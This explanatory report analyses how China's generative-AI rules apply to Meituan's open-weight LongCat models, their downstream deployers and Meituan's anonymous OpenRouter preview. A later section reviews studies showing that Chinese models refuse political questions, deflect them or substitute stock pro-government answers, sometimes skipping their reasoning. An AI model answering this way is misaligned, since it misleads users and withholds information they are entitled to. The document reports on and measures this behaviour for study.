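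The question would then be whether Meituan or the agent's developer was the provider, which the rules leave unclear. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董慧娟 and 汪彬 (2026) argue that the rules need clearer definitions and should separate the duties of direct and indirect providers.

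## Do the rules apply to LongCat's downloadable weights?

The rules probably don't apply to the weights as long as Meituan only publishes the files. The Interim Measures regulate services that supply generated content to the public in mainland China, and weights generate nothing until someone runs them. The duties fall on whoever offers a LongCat model to the public there, which may be Meituan, a start-up or a cloud company. However, the measures don't mention open source or published weights, so this conclusion depends on how one reads their definitions.

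### Is publishing weights a public service?

Article 2 excludes companies, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it as a service to the mainland public. Article 22 of the CAC's text supports applying this exclusion to published weights. It defines "generative AI technology" as models and related technology that can generate content, and a provider as someone who uses that technology to offer a service. On this reading, Meituan supplies technology when it uploads LongCat-2.0, and a service begins only when someone runs the model for the public.

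Several duties make sense only for a running service. A provider must sign an agreement with registered users, protect what they type, keep the service stable and stop illegal output. Meituan can't do any of this for a copy of the model on someone else's computer.

Lawyers at Han Kun interpret the scope of the rules in much the same way. 段 and colleagues welcomed the exclusion in 2023, and *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) still describes research, development and internal use as outside the measures. A third commentary from the firm, *AI企业出海（二）* (刘, 段, 姜 and colleagues, 2026), discusses the permit or filing that Chinese websites and apps need as internet content providers. It says a company may not need one if it only trains models, installs them privately for business customers or licenses them to other firms without serving end users. None of the three commentaries discusses a company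 that lets anyone download its weights.

The rules could also be read to apply, because Meituan both develops the models and offers them on its chat site, longcat.ai, and Chinese sites distribute the files. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 page on GitCode, a Chinese code-sharing site, is in Chinese and links to both longcat.ai and ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site. A regulator could treat the chat site and the download as parts of one offer to the mainland public. Article 22 also has an open-ended list of ways to provide a service, which mentions APIs "and other means".

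A weakness of this argument is that running the chat site makes Meituan the provider of that site but doesn't make the separate, downloadable weights a service. "Other means" must still be means of providing a service. Web searches found no Chinese lawyer or scholar who argues that publishing weights alone triggers the Interim Measures.

Meituan may still have duties under other rules. If its weights power someone else's public chatbot, Meituan is arguably a "technical supporter" that must file an algorithm under the deep synthesis rules. 解, 任 and 周 mention this filing duty but don't say whether a free download counts as technical support.

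Trial measures on AI ethics review, in force since March 2026, cover AI research and development itself when companies, universities or research institutes carry it out in China. Outside experts must review certain high-risk projects, including algorithmic models that can guide public thinking (社会意识引导能力). A general chatbot model might fall into that group. However, a company need not repeat the expert review if its existing filing included an ethics review. Meituan's pages for LongCat-Flash-Chat and LongCat-2.0 do not mention an ethics review.

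### Four ways to use the weights

The table shows how the Interim Measures would probably apply to four downstream deployers.

| Use of LongCat | Who is the provider? | What must they file? |
|---|---|---|
| A Beijing start-up opens a LongCat chatbot to the public | The start-up | An algorithm filing, plus a model filing or possibly a registration |
| A company uses LongCat only among its staff | Nobody | Nothing |
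| A Chinese cloud host sells access to mainland developers | The host, and any customer with a public product | An algorithm filing, and probably a model filing |
| A host abroad has no users in China | Nobody | Nothing |

Suppose a start-up downloads LongCat-2.0, rents servers and launches a general chatbot. The start-up chooses the filters, receives users' questions and can switch the service off, so the duties fall on it, not Meituan.

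The start-up would prefer registration to a full model filing. Running an unaltered copy might count as calling a filed model by "other means", the wording in Guangzhou's guide. But that requires LongCat to be on file, and public evidence doesn't show that it is. Even if it is, the filing would describe Meituan's service, with its filters and keyword list, and the Beijing regulator might not extend it to a copy that runs without them. The start-up should plan for a model filing unless the regulator tells it otherwise.

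The Interim Measures don't expressly require a filed base model. Article 7 requires one from a lawful source, and a download from Meituan's own page under the MIT License should qualify. Under TC260-003, a stricter technical document from 2024, providers building on another company's base model were to use one already on file. Peking University's registration form for campus AI projects includes a "no" option for whether a fine-tuned project's base model is on file. The university therefore allows for unfiled base models in its own records, but the form is not evidence that a regulator would accept one for a public service.

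If the start-up fine-tunes LongCat, it needs a model filing of its own, even if Meituan has filed the original.

A company that runs LongCat only for its own staff, such as a bank summarising documents on its own servers, has nothing to file under the Interim Measures because it offers no service to the public. Laws on data security and personal information still apply. If the bank later lets customers ask the model questions, it becomes a provider under the Measures.

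SiliconFlow, a Chinese cloud host, runs LongCat-2.0 and charges by the token, from $0.015 to $2.95 per million. Its page for the model gives no filing number and does not say whether mainland customers can buy access. If they can, SiliconFlow is a provider under the rules, and so is any customer that builds a public chatbot on its API. A host that runs a private copy for one bank's staff has a much better case for exclusion from them.

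Vultr, an American cloud company, lists LongCat-Flash-Chat and LongCat-Flash-Thinking among its models. A foreign host with no mainland users has no duties under the Interim Measures. If it began serving the mainland public, the CAC could have the service blocked. A Chinese start-up could not avoid the rules by renting LongCat from such a host, because, as 段 and colleagues point out, a domestic company that builds a foreign AI service into its own product for the mainland public must comply.

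A developer that sends a model abroad may also face China's export controls, which restrict some technologies, including voice interaction and speech synthesis. Exporters of these technologies need a licence from the provincial commerce department. 刘 and colleagues warn that a company may be exporting technology when it licenses a base model to a foreign partner or moves the model's architecture or source code to servers abroad. The lawyers do not say whether the restrictions apply to files on a public download site. LongCat-Flash-Omni handles audio, so the restrictions are more likely to matter for it than for a text model.

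### What Meituan leaves to downstream deployers

In the legal reminder on its page for LongCat-Flash-Chat, Meituan leaves compliance, including with "content safety requirements", to developers and downstream users. Meituan also warns that it has not evaluated the model for every possible application, and tells developers to check the model's accuracy, safety and fairness before using it in sensitive or high-risk situations. The GitCode page for LongCat-2.0 has the same notice in Chinese.

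The notice is consistent with how the Interim Measures divide responsibility, but it does not create that division. A start-up with a public chatbot would be a provider even without the notice, and the notice does not relieve Meituan of responsibility for longcat.ai. The notice also leaves the MIT License unchanged, so a Chinese filing is not a condition of using the weights.

Those who deploy the downloaded weights may find some duties hard to meet on their own. For example, inspectors can ask a provider where its training data came from, but Meituan's GitCode page doesn't list the sources for LongCat-2.0. A start-up that has only downloaded the files would have to rely on Meituan's technical publications or ask the company for help.

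### The anonymous preview on OpenRouter

Meituan offered a preview of LongCat-2.0 on OpenRouter as a hosted service under the code name "Owl Alpha". Developers could send it requests but could not download the model.

The preview was widely used. By the end of June 2026, it ranked first in the world by monthly calls in Hermes, second in Claude Code and third in OpenClaw, according to *美团发布LongCat-2.0大模型* (魏, 2026). All three are tools for running AI agents.

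A service offered through a foreign platform can still fall under the Interim Measures. If OpenRouter passed on requests from the mainland public, Meituan was arguably a provider offering its model through an API. If all the users were elsewhere, the exclusion applied. The published rankings do not break down usage by country, so they do not show whether Meituan complied.

The code name would have been awkward for a service open to mainland users. Article 10 requires a provider to publish the users, settings and purposes a service is meant for. A filed service must also display its model's name and filing number, so the model could hardly have stayed anonymous.

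### Do content controls travel with the weights?

A company can train a model to refuse a question or give an approved answer. This behaviour is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads them gets it too. The company can also block questions or delete answers with filters on its own servers, which are not part of the download.

DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, has both kinds of control. In the official app, server filters interrupt or overwrite answers on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026). *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested R1 through DeepSeek's API on 646 politically sensitive topics. For some of these topics, the API returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

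Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found that political controls remain when people run R1 on their own machines. They collected questions about subjects censored on the Chinese internet, removed any that one of three other models flagged as unsafe, and kept about 10,030 that R1 refused or met with a stock answer. R1 refused 2.7% of these outright. For the other 97.3%, it skipped its usual reasoning and gave a standard positive statement about China, so a test that counts only refusals could miss most of the censorship. The team selected the questions because they triggered this behaviour, so the results don't measure how often R1 censors political questions in general.

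Other providers filter heavily at the API. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) reports that Moonshot's API blocked 55 of 200 prompts critical of China before its Kimi K3 model could respond. That filter would not affect someone running the downloaded model. In the same benchmark, DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of benign requests but only 18% of those critical of China.

Most studies measure the combined effect of training and filters. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap was much smaller on less sensitive subjects, so general technical weakness is an unlikely explanation. Pan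 and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that regulation caused the refusals.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more tightly controlled test, in which requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity differed only in the place names and the word for the government. In English, four Chinese models refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in a fictional place. Kimi, for instance, helped to organise a petition in a Canadian city but refused for Chinese cities. American models showed a smaller gap, refusing 22.9% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

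When Liu and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, about 23% of the models' political answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. Some directed the user to official channels. The researchers could not distinguish controls in the weights from controls on the servers.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A foreign company that tests a Chinese model only in English could therefore miss censorship that its Chinese-speaking users would encounter.

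The evidence conflicts on how easily developers can remove controls in the weights. In *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, Albergotti (2026) describes a DeepSeek model that generated the claim that there was no evidence of Uyghur detention camps. A second model, distilled from it, generated the answer that evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". However, Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reports in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official viewpoint. The result may depend on the model and the amount of further training.

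None of this evidence shows how LongCat behaves. Neither Pan and Xu nor Liu and colleagues tested it, and Naseh and colleagues studied DeepSeek's models. Web searches found no independent test of political refusals in any LongCat model. Meituan's technical report describes safety training, so the LongCat-Flash-Chat weights should contain some learned refusals, but the report does not specify which political questions they cover.

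The filing process gives Chinese developers a reason to put political controls in the weights. Officials can test a model without its filters, and the national standard applies its 90% pass mark to the model's original output. If Meituan prepares one set of weights for both longcat.ai and public download, the rules for the chat site could shape the downloaded model too. One could check this by asking longcat.ai and an unfiltered copy of the same version the same questions in Chinese and English.

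### Official policy on open-source AI

The official texts do not ban releasing weights. The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published in September 2025, is guidance rather than law. It warns that flaws in a base model can pass into products built on it. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, has a new article on AI that supports research and calls for stronger risk monitoring and safety supervision. It sets no conditions for publishing a model.

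In July 2026, The Straits Times reported that Chinese officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology. The article does not name Meituan among the companies. Two weeks later, Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reported that Beijing was weighing controls on model weights, training data and chip designs. Such controls could apply to Meituan as the publisher of LongCat, even if it offered no service in China.

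Between those two reports, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage "open source and openness". Some observers took this as an endorsement of open weights. Stanford University researcher Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

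Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a ban, because the best models need expensive hardware, Chinese platforms check users' identities, and the weights already contain some political controls. Webster thinks a serious cyberattack or a biological threat is more likely to change official policy. Even then, the government could order developers to remove dangerous material from training data or strengthen refusals instead of stopping all releases.

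Companies may also keep their best models closed for commercial reasons. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, then returned to publishing weights for its top models with Qwen 3.8.
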